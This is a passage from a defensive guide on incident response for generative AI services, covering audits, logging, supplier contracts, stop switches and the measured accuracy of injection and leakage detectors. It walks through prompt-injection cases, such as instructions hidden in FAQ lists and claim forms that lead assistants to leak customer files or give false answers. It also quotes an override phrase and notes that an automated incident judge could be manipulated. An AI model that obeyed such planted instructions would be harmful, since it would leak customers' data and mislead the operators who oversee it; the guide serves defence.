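A good argument for this arrangement is that developers release models so often that a list of audited models would always be out of date, while a well-built platform can protect the data whichever model runs on it. The drawback is that the model determines what goes into an answer or a tool request. The arrangement is reasonable if the model only answers officials who are already entitled to see the documents. It offers much less assurance if the model can send e-mail or change records, because security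 then depends on how the ministry has connected its tools.

### What an auditor should ask to see

DS-920 adds AI to the system audits that ministries already carry out. Auditors should consider risks specific to generative AI, and the chief AI officer takes part. DS-920 also encourages ministries to share useful findings with the government's advisory board, since there is still little experience in auditing such systems.

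Its procurement checklist has 33 numbered requirements, many of which an auditor outside government could also use. For each measure, it suggests evidence to request, mostly documents that explain how the supplier has implemented the measure or how it checks the result. A supplier can write a convincing document about a filter that works badly, so an auditor should also ask for the results.

| Ask to see | What to look for | DS-920 item |
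|---|---|---|
| A map of everything the service can read, change or contact | Copies of documents, memory and logs, as well as the original files | 6 |
| The risk assessment | A date later than the last new tool or data source, and a named owner | |
| The statement of applicability | Controls for AI-specific risks, and sensible reasons for exclusions | |
| The rights of the search and the orchestrator | The settings on the running system, compared with the design | 26 |
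| Results of injection tests | The model version, interface, safeguards and number of attempts | 26 |
| Security checks during development | Reviews of the code that connects the model to files and tools | 28 |
| The model's name and version | A record of the checks made before the last major update | 8, 13 |
| The incident procedure | Both security incidents and risk cases, with a record of a rehearsal | 4 |
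| Ways to contain a failure and recover | A test in which somebody actually used them | 27 |
| Technical records of the system, its models and its data | Enough detail to work out later how the service behaved | 33 |
| Certificates and ISMAP entries | A scope that includes the service in question | |
| The list of accepted risks | A signature from someone with the authority to accept them | |

DS-920 treats item 27, on containment and recovery, as a basic requirement only for systems that need high reliability. An auditor should ask about it anyway if the service can take actions, because stopping an agent halfway through a task is harder than switching off a chatbot.

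The auditor should also watch at least one test. For the support assistant, the insurer can create two test customers and put an invented fact in the second one's file, such as a claim for a stolen cello. The auditor logs in as the first customer and tries to get the assistant to mention the cello, first by asking directly and then with injected instructions. If the assistant mentions it even once, the access restriction has failed.

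A clean result must be interpreted more carefully. If the search can open only the first customer's files, a few attempts and a check of the settings are fairly convincing, because ordinary software enforces the rule the same way each time. Tests of the model's own resistance to injection need many more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a given type of attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful.

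Such tests can themselves cause incidents. Control 8.34 of ISO/IEC 27002 covers protecting systems during audit testing. The auditor should use invented records, agree on the time with the people who run the service, and make sure any e-mail the assistant sends goes to an address the insurer controls.

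## Preparing contracts, logs and ways to stop part of the service

An incident team can read only the logs set up beforehand, and it can switch off a single tool only if the software allows it. It also depends on other companies, which may help slowly or not at all unless a contract requires them to. ISO/IEC 27035-1 places this preparation in its first phase, plan and prepare. For AI systems, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out a framework, AI-IRS, that helps an organisation find out what it is missing.

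### Why AI-IRS expects prevention to fail more often

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* (2026) presents a framework based on the premise that AI incidents are inevitable. The designers of a conventional system know its parts in advance, so they can decide what to log and what counts as abnormal. In an AI service, the documents and outside services behind an answer can differ between requests. The parts also depend on each other, so a fault in one can spread, and some risks appear only in use. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a set of slides by the institute's chief researcher, adds that tests before launch rely on assumed conditions, while real users, data and tools also affect how a system behaves.

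The same features make the response harder. Staff struggle to find the cause because they can't see inside the model and often can't reproduce what it did. They also struggle to decide which part to stop, so they tend to stop everything.

Most AI models stay fixed between versions, so the institute overstates its case when it describes AI systems as updating themselves while they run. The changes come from the documents, the memory, the tools and the version of the model that the developer serves. An organisation can record all of these changes and reverse most of them, which helps it prepare for incidents.

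AI-IRS does not replace prevention. The institute wants preventive controls for known risks and "detective controls" for other risks, a term it uses more broadly than usual to include containment and recovery.

### Observability and controllability

AI-IRS assesses a system by its observability and controllability. Observability is how far people can follow the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and the flow of data through it, ideally in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, for instance by stopping or replacing one part.

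One of the institute's hypothetical cases shows the difference they make. An attacker hides an instruction in the list of frequently asked questions that a call centre's assistant searches. At two in the afternoon, the assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. There are four possible combinations:

- **Neither observable nor controllable ("unmanaged").** The developer and the provider both report that nothing is wrong, returns swamp the warehouse, and the company suspends its use of AI without learning the cause.
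- **Observable but not controllable ("limited control").** Staff can see which entry the answers come from but can't withdraw it, perhaps because only the provider can change the search.
- **Controllable but not observable ("limited observation").** Staff can switch the assistant off. They can't tell whether the model or the list is at fault, so they switch off too much and don't know when it is safe to restart.
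- **Both ("ideal").** Monitoring picks up the altered entry, the software switches to a backup list, and the assistant keeps working.

Many organisations with a simple chatbot are probably in the third position, since almost any chatbot can be switched off. They should improve their logs first. For an agent that can ship goods or delete files, being able to stop one action quickly is more urgent than better logs, because logs cannot undo the damage.

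Nimura describes observability and controllability as measurable, but neither has a unit yet, so an organisation can choose its own. To measure observability, it could take 50 recent answers and count those for which staff can name every document the model received. To measure controllability, it could time how long the person on duty takes to disable one tool.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) describes its purpose as raising awareness, not listing best practices. Nimura still called AI-IRS a conceptual framework in May 2026, and neither the book nor the slides contain trial results. The institute's before-and-after stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence that it works.

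### How AI-IRS fits the NIST and ISO/IEC documents

The Japan AI Safety Institute builds on SP 800-61r3, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the institute, the guide divides incident response into four stages, from preparation, through detecting and containing the incident, to the work that follows it.

This is out of date. The guide itself, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), presents those stages as the previous model, from the 2012 edition. According to the guide, that model suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organizations should not wait until it ends to draw lessons. The new model has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

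The mistake weakens AI-IRS only slightly, because Nelson and colleagues map the old stages to the new functions and let organisations use whichever model suits them. The institute is also right that the guide doesn't explain how to handle an AI system's changing behaviour. But the guide no longer gives detailed instructions for any technology, because such instructions change too quickly to maintain in one document. It does list AI among the risks that should inform decisions during an incident.

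The frameworks correspond roughly as follows:

| ISO/IEC 27035-1 | NIST SP 800-61r3 | AI-IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and prepare | Govern, identify, protect | Design the system for both measures |
| Detect and report | Detect | Observability |
| Assess and decide | Detect | Observability |
| Respond | Respond, recover | Controllability, plus observability to find the cause |
| Learn lessons | Improvement, a category within identify | Update the component records and the available stop measures |

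The fit is weakest at "assess and decide", because observability supplies facts but somebody still has to apply the definition of an incident to them. AI-IRS also concentrates on the emergency, from detection to recovery, so the NIST guide is the better source for contracts, staff roles and inventories.

### What to log for each request

DS-920, the guideline from the デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, requires ministries to log inputs, outputs and access to a generative AI system. That is enough to check whether staff use it properly, but often not enough to explain a bad answer. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends also recording the sources a search returned and the context the model received. A useful record of one request would contain these fields:

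| Field | What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Number, time, conversation | Which records belong together |
| User | Account and access rights at that moment | Whether the user could properly see the material |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Whether the problem began with an update |
| System prompt | Version number, with the text stored separately | Whether somebody changed the instructions |
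| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and passage | Where a false statement or hidden instruction came from |
| Memory | Notes read and written | Whether an earlier conversation affected this one |
| Tool calls | Request, account used, result | What the service did, and with whose rights |
| Output | The model's text and what the user saw | Whether a filter or other software changed the answer |

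Suppose the insurer's support assistant gives a customer somebody else's address. The insurer couldn't identify the cause from the question and final answer alone. If the search returned the other person's file, the access restriction failed. If the address came from a memory note, somebody has to trace the conversation that created the note. If the address wasn't in the text the model received, the model memorised it or made it up. If the model wrote a correct answer but the customer saw a different one, the fault is in the software that delivered it.

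A label such as "latest" does not identify a model version, because the developer can change what it points to. A document's name does not identify its contents if somebody later edits the document, so the insurer needs to keep old versions. The software around the model should write the log, not the model itself. That software should also record tool requests it refused, which can be the earliest trace of an attack.

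The Japan AI Safety Institute also suggests recording an agent's "thought processes", the text in which it works through a task. This text is worth keeping as a lead for investigators, but some developers return only a summary of it, and even the full version may not reflect what determined the result.

### Privacy, cost and leaks from the log

Storing the log usually costs less than protecting it and paying people to examine it. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and the model receives 80 kilobytes of text for each, full copies of that text take up about 290 gigabytes a year. An agent that calls the model 50 times per request could produce 50 times as much, but most of that is repetition, and the software can save space by storing only what each step adds.

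DS-920 tells ministries to inform users that the system may collect their login history, prompts and outputs, for example to investigate a problem. For systems open to the public, it recommends individual consent to the terms of use. But its procurement sheet suggests that, if members of the public may enter personal information, the system should in principle use their input only to answer them. Taken literally, this would rule out logging the input for an investigation. A more sensible reading is that it rules out training and other reuse but allows a limited log if users know about it. A ministry should settle this in its privacy notice before launch.

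The log is also an attractive target because it holds a second copy of so much confidential material. The insurer can reduce the danger by keeping two logs. A routine log would contain identifiers, versions and tool names but no conversation text. A separate encrypted log would hold the text, which incident team members could open only with a colleague's approval. The software should remove passwords before writing to either log. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends sharing such information in tiers, separating privileged access and recording who uses it.

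How long to keep logs depends partly on how late customers may learn of a flaw. Microsoft published EchoLeak in June 2025, about five months after researchers found it. A customer that deleted its logs after 90 days could have checked only as far back as mid-March. Keeping the routine log for a year and the full text of conversations for a shorter period is a reasonable compromise, though an investigator may then know which document was involved but be unable to read the conversation.

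Organisations also need a way to suspend deletion when an incident begins. In ministries, chat inputs and outputs can become official documents once staff share them within the organisation, so copying a conversation into an incident file may change the rules for deleting it.

### What DS-920 asks of suppliers

DS-920 has two check sheets for buying generative AI. The procurement sheet lists what a ministry should require from bidders, and the contract sheet lists what the parties should agree on. In the procurement sheet, "basic" items normally go into every specification, while "optional" items earn a bidder extra points. Ministries can adjust both sheets to the project, so a small trial doesn't need every measure.

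| Procurement item | Requirement | Status | Worth adding to the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Teams and procedures for security incidents and risk cases | Basic | Help while the cause is still unknown |
| 6 | Proper handling of inputs, outputs and other data | Basic | A deadline and format for handing over logs |
| 8 | Ability to state the model and its version | Basic | The version in every log record |
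| 9 | Disclosure of hidden prompts and settings, within reason | Optional | Disclosure during any serious incident |
| 12 | A design that makes it easier to change supplier or system | Basic | A tested alternative model |
| 13 | Reduced risk from major updates and migrations | Basic | Notice, and a period when both versions are available |
| 27 | Rapid containment and recovery | Basic if the system needs high reliability | The same duty for any service that can take actions |
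| 33 | Verifiable development and supply | Basic | Access to the technical records after an incident |

For item 4, DS-920 suggests a contact point, a responsible senior manager, assigned roles, a process for notifying those affected, and rehearsals. The supplier should also accept incident reports from users and cooperate in the response. However, the requirement covers only risk cases within the supplier's responsibility. At the start of an incident, nobody may know who is responsible, and a supplier could decline to investigate until the ministry proves that the supplier is at fault. The contract should therefore require cooperation until the parties establish the cause.

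The rules on handing over data and on audits are also weak. Section 6.7 tells ministries only to consider obtaining the data they need from the supplier, carrying out audits, and writing both into the contract. A ministry can follow this section and still leave these rights out of the contract, in which case it will have to negotiate for them during an incident.

Nelson and colleagues add that the contract should define who may act for the customer, including whether the supplier may switch off a service immediately. It should also state whether the supplier may share details of the incident with its other customers without identifying the affected customer. Such sharing can be valuable because a supplier that sees the same attack on several customers may detect it earlier than any of them could.

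The insurer might agree on the following terms with its provider. The figures are only examples, and the insurer should set its own to leave enough time for its legal deadlines:

- The provider has a contact on duty at all hours, who acknowledges a report within one hour.
- It stops deleting relevant logs as soon as the insurer asks.
- It hands over the insurer's own request records within 24 hours, in a format that software can read.
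- Either side may disable a tool or document source without the other's consent, but must inform the other immediately.
- The provider gives 60 days' notice before it changes or retires a model.
- After a serious incident, it delivers a written account of the cause and allows an independent audit.
- The two companies rehearse an incident together once a year.

Ministries can't normally use a service for confidential information if it is available only on standard terms. They also have to check the standard terms against DS-920's sheets and consider an individual contract if they need more than those terms provide. A small company has less bargaining power, but it can still choose a service that lets it export its own logs and disable tools itself.

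An agent that orders goods or makes agreements also raises the question of who is bound by an order nobody intended. The Japan AI Safety Institute points to the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. Under the model law, the parties can agree whose action an automated order counts as. If they have no such agreement, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system to place orders. The other party can't rely on an unexpected action if it knew, or could reasonably have known, that this person did not expect it.

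A model law applies only where a state enacts it. The institute also fears that users will bear too much of the risk because people know AI can be unpredictable. An insurer whose agent orders repairs can avoid some disputes over that risk by agreeing with its builders that a person must confirm orders above a certain amount.

### What a provider cannot obtain from the model developer

Even a good contract between the insurer and its provider doesn't bind the developer. The developer of a commercial model will rarely hand over the model, its training data or a full list of changes between two versions. It can't share other customers' conversations, which might show whether an attack was widespread. It may also be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer, because no explanation is stored.

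DS-920 reflects this limit. It requires ministries to obtain information about the model, its architecture and its main performance figures, but only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about the training data.

The provider should concentrate on the information it can get. It can ask the developer to return an exact version identifier with every answer, announce retirements in advance, and name a security contact. It can keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives from it. It can also save a few hundred test questions with their answers, and rerun the questions after an update or when it suspects a change. Comparing the new answers with the saved ones can show that the model's behaviour has changed, though it won't explain that behaviour.

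Some developers offer not to retain customers' conversations. This reduces the damage if someone breaks into the developer's systems, but it also means the developer has no conversations to hand over after an incident, so the provider's own log may be the only record.

A provider that fine-tunes a model is responsible for the training records. In the institute's hypothetical case about mislabelled data, the developer maintained that its original model was sound, the company that fine-tuned it had no training logs, and nobody found the cause. A provider that runs a downloadable model can keep the exact file indefinitely, but may have no developer to contact.

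### Stop points

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends control over the smallest possible unit. In a service that searches documents, the units include the data sources and search conditions, and in an agent they include individual outside calls, modules and writes to memory. For the insurer's assistant, this means building roughly these stop points:

| Stop point | How to build it | What can go wrong |
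|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one document source | Label each passage with its source, and let staff exclude that source from the search | Copies remain in memory or stored answers |
| Disable one tool | Give each tool its own credentials, which staff can revoke | An agent reaches the same system through another tool |
| Freeze memory | Provide separate switches for reading and writing notes | Blocking new notes leaves old ones active |
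| Return to an earlier model | Keep an older version or another developer's model ready | The developer has retired the version, or it resists injection less well |
| Return to an earlier system prompt | Store every version | The old prompt doesn't match the current tools |
| Switch to human staff | Prepare a queue, instructions and access to the files | There are too few people |

Each switch has to work outside the model, because injected text may override an instruction in the system prompt. For example, revoking the service's e-mail credential prevents it from sending e-mail, whatever the model writes. The institute also recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges, which keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. If an agent has access to the company's own servers, the switches have to be stored where the agent's account can't access them.

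DS-920's suggestions for item 27 come from AI-IRS and include switching to another model, installing the isolated interface, and removing malicious training data with further training. The last is slow because it requires training the model again. Returning to a version trained before the data arrived is much faster, if the insurer kept one.

Human staff are the most dependable fallback but can handle far fewer requests. If one employee can answer 60 questions a day, replacing an assistant that handles 10,000 a day would take 167 people. If only 5% of the questions are urgent, nine people can answer those while the rest wait. The insurer therefore needs a way to identify urgent questions without the assistant, such as a form for reporting a burst pipe.

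Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. The person on duty at night should be able to take any stopping measure that is easy to reverse, such as disabling one tool. A manager can decide whether to close the whole service, as long as staff can reach that manager at night.

The insurer should then test the switches. Nimura distinguishes recreating real incidents from repeating the pre-launch tests, which is not enough. The insurer could put a harmless instruction in a fictitious claim form, let the assistant read it, and time how long the team takes to find and withdraw the form. A switch that worked a year ago may fail today if someone has since connected a new tool using the old tool's credentials.

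### Component inventories and an AI that judges incidents

An organisation can only disable a tool it knows about. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions. When somebody reports a flaw in a component, the organisation can check its SBOMs to see where it uses that component.

The G7's cybersecurity working group has published a shared vision for extending such lists to AI. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the list would cover models, training, datasets, safety and security properties, system characteristics, performance, licences and infrastructure. Software should generate it automatically in a machine-readable form and keep it up to date. Digital signatures and hashes (short values computed from a file's contents) would show whether anyone had altered a component or the list.

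Even a complete inventory has important limits:

- It shows what a system contains, not how the system behaves. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't directly detect prompt injection or an agent out of control.
- A matching hash proves that a file is the one on the list, but the file may have contained poisoned data from the start.
- Matching components against public vulnerability databases works poorly for hosted services, which may have no version number to look up, as with EchoLeak.
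- The list depends on suppliers, and a developer that keeps its training data secret will leave that part vague.

The insurer can still start with its own list of models, prompts, document sources, tools, credentials and owners. The list should include agents that employees build for themselves. If a ministry's system lets staff create agents, DS-920 requires the ministry either to restrict agents that act without a person judging the output, or to have staff report them before use. DS-920 also suggests checking the SBOM or similar information for a plug-in tool before connecting it.

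AI-IRS would combine the inventory, the logs and the stop points in one automatic system. Developers and providers would record each component, its dependencies and the stop measures available for it. An AI that the Japan AI Safety Institute calls "AI as an Incident Judge" would compare these records with logs and alerts, infer which component caused the problem, and choose the smallest stop measure that would contain the problem. Software around the AI system would carry out the stop. The judge would learn from the result and respond faster next time.

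The best argument for this preparation is how fast an agent can act. In the institute's warehouse example, an agent ships goods in the middle of the night and the shipment is complete before anyone notices, so no human team could reliably intervene in time.

But the judge has to read the same material that misled the agent, including any hidden instructions. An attacker could try to make it conclude that nothing is wrong, or that it should shut down a healthy service. If it learns from its own conclusions, it may also repeat a wrong diagnosis with growing confidence. An organisation that wants the judge's speed can limit it to reversible stops on a fixed list that ordinary software enforces. A person should decide when to restart the part, because a mistaken restart gives the attacker another chance, which is worse than losing some hours of service to a mistaken stop.

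## Detecting and assessing events

Logs and stop points help only after someone notices a problem. In the "detect and report" and "assess and decide" phases of ISO/IEC 27035-1, staff gather signs of trouble and judge which ones are incidents. This is harder for an AI service because an attack can look like ordinary text, and a busy service handles a large volume of it.

### Where the first signs come from

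| Source | What it finds well | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Offensive answers, a stranger's data on the screen | Data that leaves without anyone seeing it, plausible false answers |
| Sampled conversations | Frequent errors, bias, use for the wrong purpose | Rare attacks |
| Automated detectors | Familiar attack wording, data in a fixed format | New wording, paraphrased secrets |
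| Planted records | Theft of many files | Theft of a few chosen files |
| Unusual tool calls | New destinations, sudden bulk access | Data sent by an approved route, false answers |
| Outside researchers | Flaws in the provider's product | Whether anyone has used the flaw |

A customer who sees somebody else's address will probably complain, but the person whose address was shown won't know it happened. During an attack like EchoLeak, the employee would notice a broken image at most. The insurer can make complaints more useful by adding a report button that attaches the request number.

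Sampling finds problems that users don't report. DS-920, from デジタル社会推進会議幹事会, suggests that the officials who run a system check a sample of its logged prompts and outputs for poor or biased answers, use for unrelated purposes, and personal or confidential information that the system was not meant to receive. It also suggests user surveys, but does not set a sample size for the log checks. If staff read 100 random conversations a day, they have an 87% chance on any given day of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 50. For an attack that appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance is about 1%.

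*生成AIおよびAIエージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a handbook written by participants in a training programme run by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), describes three levels of log review. It does not represent IPA's official view. At the lowest level, the company stores logs and checks them periodically, and for important systems a person reads a small share every day. The middle level adds automatic alerts for keywords and patterns. At the highest level, a second AI checks everything the first one receives, which roughly doubles the usage cost and creates another system to audit. Most companies would do well to start with the daily reading, since staff also learn from it what normal conversations look like.

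Planted records are invented entries that no legitimate request should bring up. Suppose the insurer adds 200 fictitious customers to its 200,000 real ones and has software search all outputs and outgoing messages for their names. The chance that an attacker copies at least one fictitious customer's file is over 99% if they copy 5,000 files at random, but only 0.1% if they copy one. The names should be unusual enough to remain recognizable after the text is summarized or translated.

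Monitoring tool calls detects an attack by its effect, so rewording the attack does not hide it. The monitoring software can raise an alert if the assistant writes to an address it has never used or opens 400 files in a minute. IPA recommends also watching for gradual changes, such as those caused by poisoned memory. A baseline that updates every week could incorporate such a change, so the insurer should keep a fixed baseline for comparison.

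Outside researchers found both EchoLeak and the Grok flaw. Their reports show that an attack is possible, so the insurer has to search its own logs to find out whether one happened. The insurer also needs a published security contact, or a researcher's warning may sit in the customer service queue for days.

### How accurate injection detectors are

An injection detector is usually a small model that reads each document or tool result before the main model does. Its accuracy is measured by the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). Developers often publish impressive figures for both, but these can change completely on a different test.

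In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors on three datasets. BIPIA contains e-mails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. To obtain harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without attacks and recorded the results. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled every result that had changed as injected. The table shows four of the detectors. Liu measured the catch rates with each detector set to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the dataset.

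| Detector | Caught in BIPIA | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would miss nearly all AgentDojo-style attacks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples and most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, although it included Liu's instructions only as short prompts. Training on those instructions did not improve detection, since PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Detection depended on whether the training texts had the same form as the texts the detector later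 had to check.

False alarm rates varied just as much. At their default settings, the detectors flagged between 0% and over 90% of harmless tool results. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. Such errors add up because a task may need several tool results. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless results in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

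These catch rates are probably higher than the detectors would achieve in real use. The attacks were fixed texts from public collections, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting an attack until it gets through. Liu also chose each threshold using the test data, which favours the detectors. Closed commercial products were not tested.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic attacks in *BrowseSafe++*. Most of their 38,675 injections come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote each page to remove private information and made a copy without the injection, so that a detector could not succeed only by recognising the topic. Of the general models they tested as detectors, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but it flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% to 5%, but missed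 more attacks. A small detector that the researchers trained beat both overall, with false-positive rates from 1.35% to 7.4% depending on the page format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

However, the small detector had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection. Liu's results suggest that it could do much worse on pages from other sources. The researchers also found most of their live examples through an existing classifier and a list of text patterns, so the test lacks attacks that neither recognised.

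Harmless text about security is particularly difficult to classify. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found no threshold that gave an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of such texts from outside sources. Extra training on difficult harmless examples almost eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own examples but hardly reduced them on the outside ones. The tests covered only single messages in English, so a Japanese insurer needs its own tests.

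Chen and colleagues also found that models can obey attacks that they are able to recognise. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when asked separately. An incident team should therefore use the tool calls to judge whether an attack succeeded, rather than assume that it failed because the model can recognise it.

### How accurate leakage detectors are

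In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of tools that find personal information, the widely used tool Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found just 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. This weakness was much less visible in its overall score, so a buyer of a leakage detector should ask for results by type of data.

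Simple patterns do better on data with a predictable format. *SafeGPT* (2026) reports that, in tests on synthetic prompts, patterns alone found 66.7% of those containing personal data, while the paper's more elaborate tool found 70.0%. On business scenarios, the tool caught 68.2% of the unsafe prompts (15 of 22) but flagged 78.6% of the harmless ones (22 of 28). The test was small, but a filter that blocks harmless work this often would soon drive staff to their private chatbots.

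Some secrets have no fixed format. IPA's handbook gives the example of an employee who asks for a draft press release about buying the largest company in the industry. The handbook describes such cases as extremely difficult to detect reliably and recommends starting with a clear reminder on the input screen.

### Why most alarms are false

As with the filter for leaks in answers, even a very accurate injection detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the insurer's provider handles 1,000,000 requests a day for all its customers, and one in 10,000 carries an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

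1. There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them.
2. There are 999,900 harmless requests, and it flags about 1,000 of them.
3. Of roughly 1,095 alarms, 95 are real, or about 9%.

In general, if p is the share of requests that carry an attack, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Few of the detectors tested above came close to catching 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table applies some of the measured rates to the same million requests. The catch rates in the last two rows follow from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues published.

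| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Horizon-Labs, AgentDojo | 82.2% | 1% | 82 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Chen and colleagues' own detector, web pages in HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 98 | 13,499 | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, web pages in HTML | 97% | 14.3% | 97 | 143,186 | 0.07% |

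The provider's real traffic would give different figures, but false alarms would probably still far outnumber real ones. For example, Chen and colleagues began their own search with about 1.09 million pages that the classifier or the text patterns had flagged as suspicious. After three AI models had each judged every page twice, only 5.3% of the pages counted as containing an injection.

At five minutes per alarm, handling 1,095 alarms a day takes 91 hours, which is full-time work for 11 or 12 people. The provider can reduce this workload in several ways.

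The provider can reduce false alarms by screening only requests that include text from outside, since that is where hidden instructions arrive. If only 50,000 of the million requests include such text, and all 100 attacks are among them, the same detector produces 95 real alarms and 50 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. The provider would need a separate check for attacks that users type themselves.

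**Requiring a second sign** can filter out false alarms. Suppose a second check, such as whether the model then tried to contact a new address, confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 real and 50 false alarms, so 63% are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second detector trained on the same examples might repeat the first one's errors.

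The software can also respond by itself when a mistake would do little harm. It might withhold the flagged passage from the model, or let the model answer without access to tools, and offer the customer a human clerk. Staff then review groups of alarms instead of individual ones. If 300 alarms come from a standard letter that includes "please disregard our previous instructions", one person can deal with them all in a few minutes.

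Before any of this, the provider should measure false alarms on its own traffic, as Liu recommends. Small changes in format can greatly affect the false-alarm rate. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's tool results, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default setting fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught almost as many attacks.

None of these measures reveals the five attacks a day that the detector misses. Reading a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests each day would find one only about once every 200 days. Limits on what the assistant can do are the main protection against the missed attacks.

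### From a flagged request to an incident

Once an alarm looks real, someone must decide whether it is an incident. According to ISMS.online's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A Control 5.25*, the 2022 control advises organisations to categorise events before escalating them. It also refers to any staff who analyse and resolve incidents, whereas the 2013 version mentioned a dedicated response team. The broader wording makes sense for an AI service, because the person who understands the alarm may be an engineer who maintains the document search. ISO/IEC 27035-3 (ISO, 2020), the part of the series on response operations, includes an annex with example incident criteria that organisations can adapt.

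Take again the claim form with a hidden instruction to e-mail the customer's file to an outside address. Three outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Under JIS Q 27000:2019 | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The detector removes the instruction before the model reads it | Event | Record it and look for similar forms |
| The model obeys and requests the e-mail, but nothing leaves | Depends on why nothing left | Find out what stopped it |
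| The file reaches the outside address | Incident | Start the response |

The blocked instruction is unwanted, but it has little chance of harming operations or information. It is a near miss, like the phishing e-mail that an alert worker reports in one of IsecT's examples. It is still worth ten minutes of someone's time, because the same sender may have submitted other forms, worded differently, that the detector missed. If 50 such forms arrive in a week, the insurer can treat them together as one incident.

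If the model followed the attacker's instructions but they had no effect, the classification depends on whether a control or luck prevented the harm. If the software blocked the email because the assistant is not permitted to send to outside addresses, the next attempt will fail too, and the insurer can leave the case classified as an event. If the email failed because the attacker mistyped the address or the mail server was down, the next attempt may succeed, so the insurer should classify the case as an incident under both JIS Q 27000:2019 and ISO/IEC 27035-1.

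A disclosure is almost always an incident. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when the file held only public information or the recipient already had the right to read it. The person on duty should also check whether the disclosure is a risk case under DS-920, because risk cases need a separate report.

Many alarms will not fit into one of these rows at first, because the log may show that the assistant sent a message but not what the message contained. The insurer can set a time limit, such as four hours, after which an unresolved alarm counts as an incident, so that a difficult case does not stay undecided over a weekend. Whoever decides should write down the facts, the definition used and the reason, especially when they decide that nothing happened. If a customer complains three months later, that note may be the only explanation of why nobody investigated further.

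### How severe the incident is

Severity determines who gets a call at night and which incident comes first if there are two. ISO/IEC 27035-2, the part of the series on planning, leaves the scale to each organisation but gives examples in an annex. Rapid7's *ISO/IEC 27035-2 Review (cont.)* (2017) describes two approaches from the 2016 edition:

- One has four classes of severity, the highest being "very serious". It sorts incidents separately by threat, such as natural disaster, infrastructure failure or technical attack.
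- The other sorts incidents by loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates consequences from 1 to 10. The consequences include financial loss, loss of personal data and loss of goodwill. For breaches of the law, the rating depends on the possible fine or prison term.

The current edition keeps an annex on categorising, evaluating and prioritising events and incidents. However, according to the final draft by ISO (2022), a single paragraph has replaced section C.3 of the annex, so an organisation that copied its scale from the old edition should compare the two editions.

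IPA's handbook lists seven kinds of harm: leaks, actions beyond the system's permissions, altered data, loss of service, reliance on false or poor output, harm to third parties, and excessive charges. These are easier to apply early on, when staff can see the harm but not the cause, than the threat categories that Rapid7 mentions. Those categories also suit AI services poorly. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong files without any attacker involved, the incident is neither a technical attack nor an infrastructure failure.

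The scale below is one way for an AI service to measure how severe an incident is, which neither set of categories does. The team gives each factor 0 to 3 points and adds them up.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data | None or public | Internal | Personal or confidential | Medical records, passwords, trade secrets |
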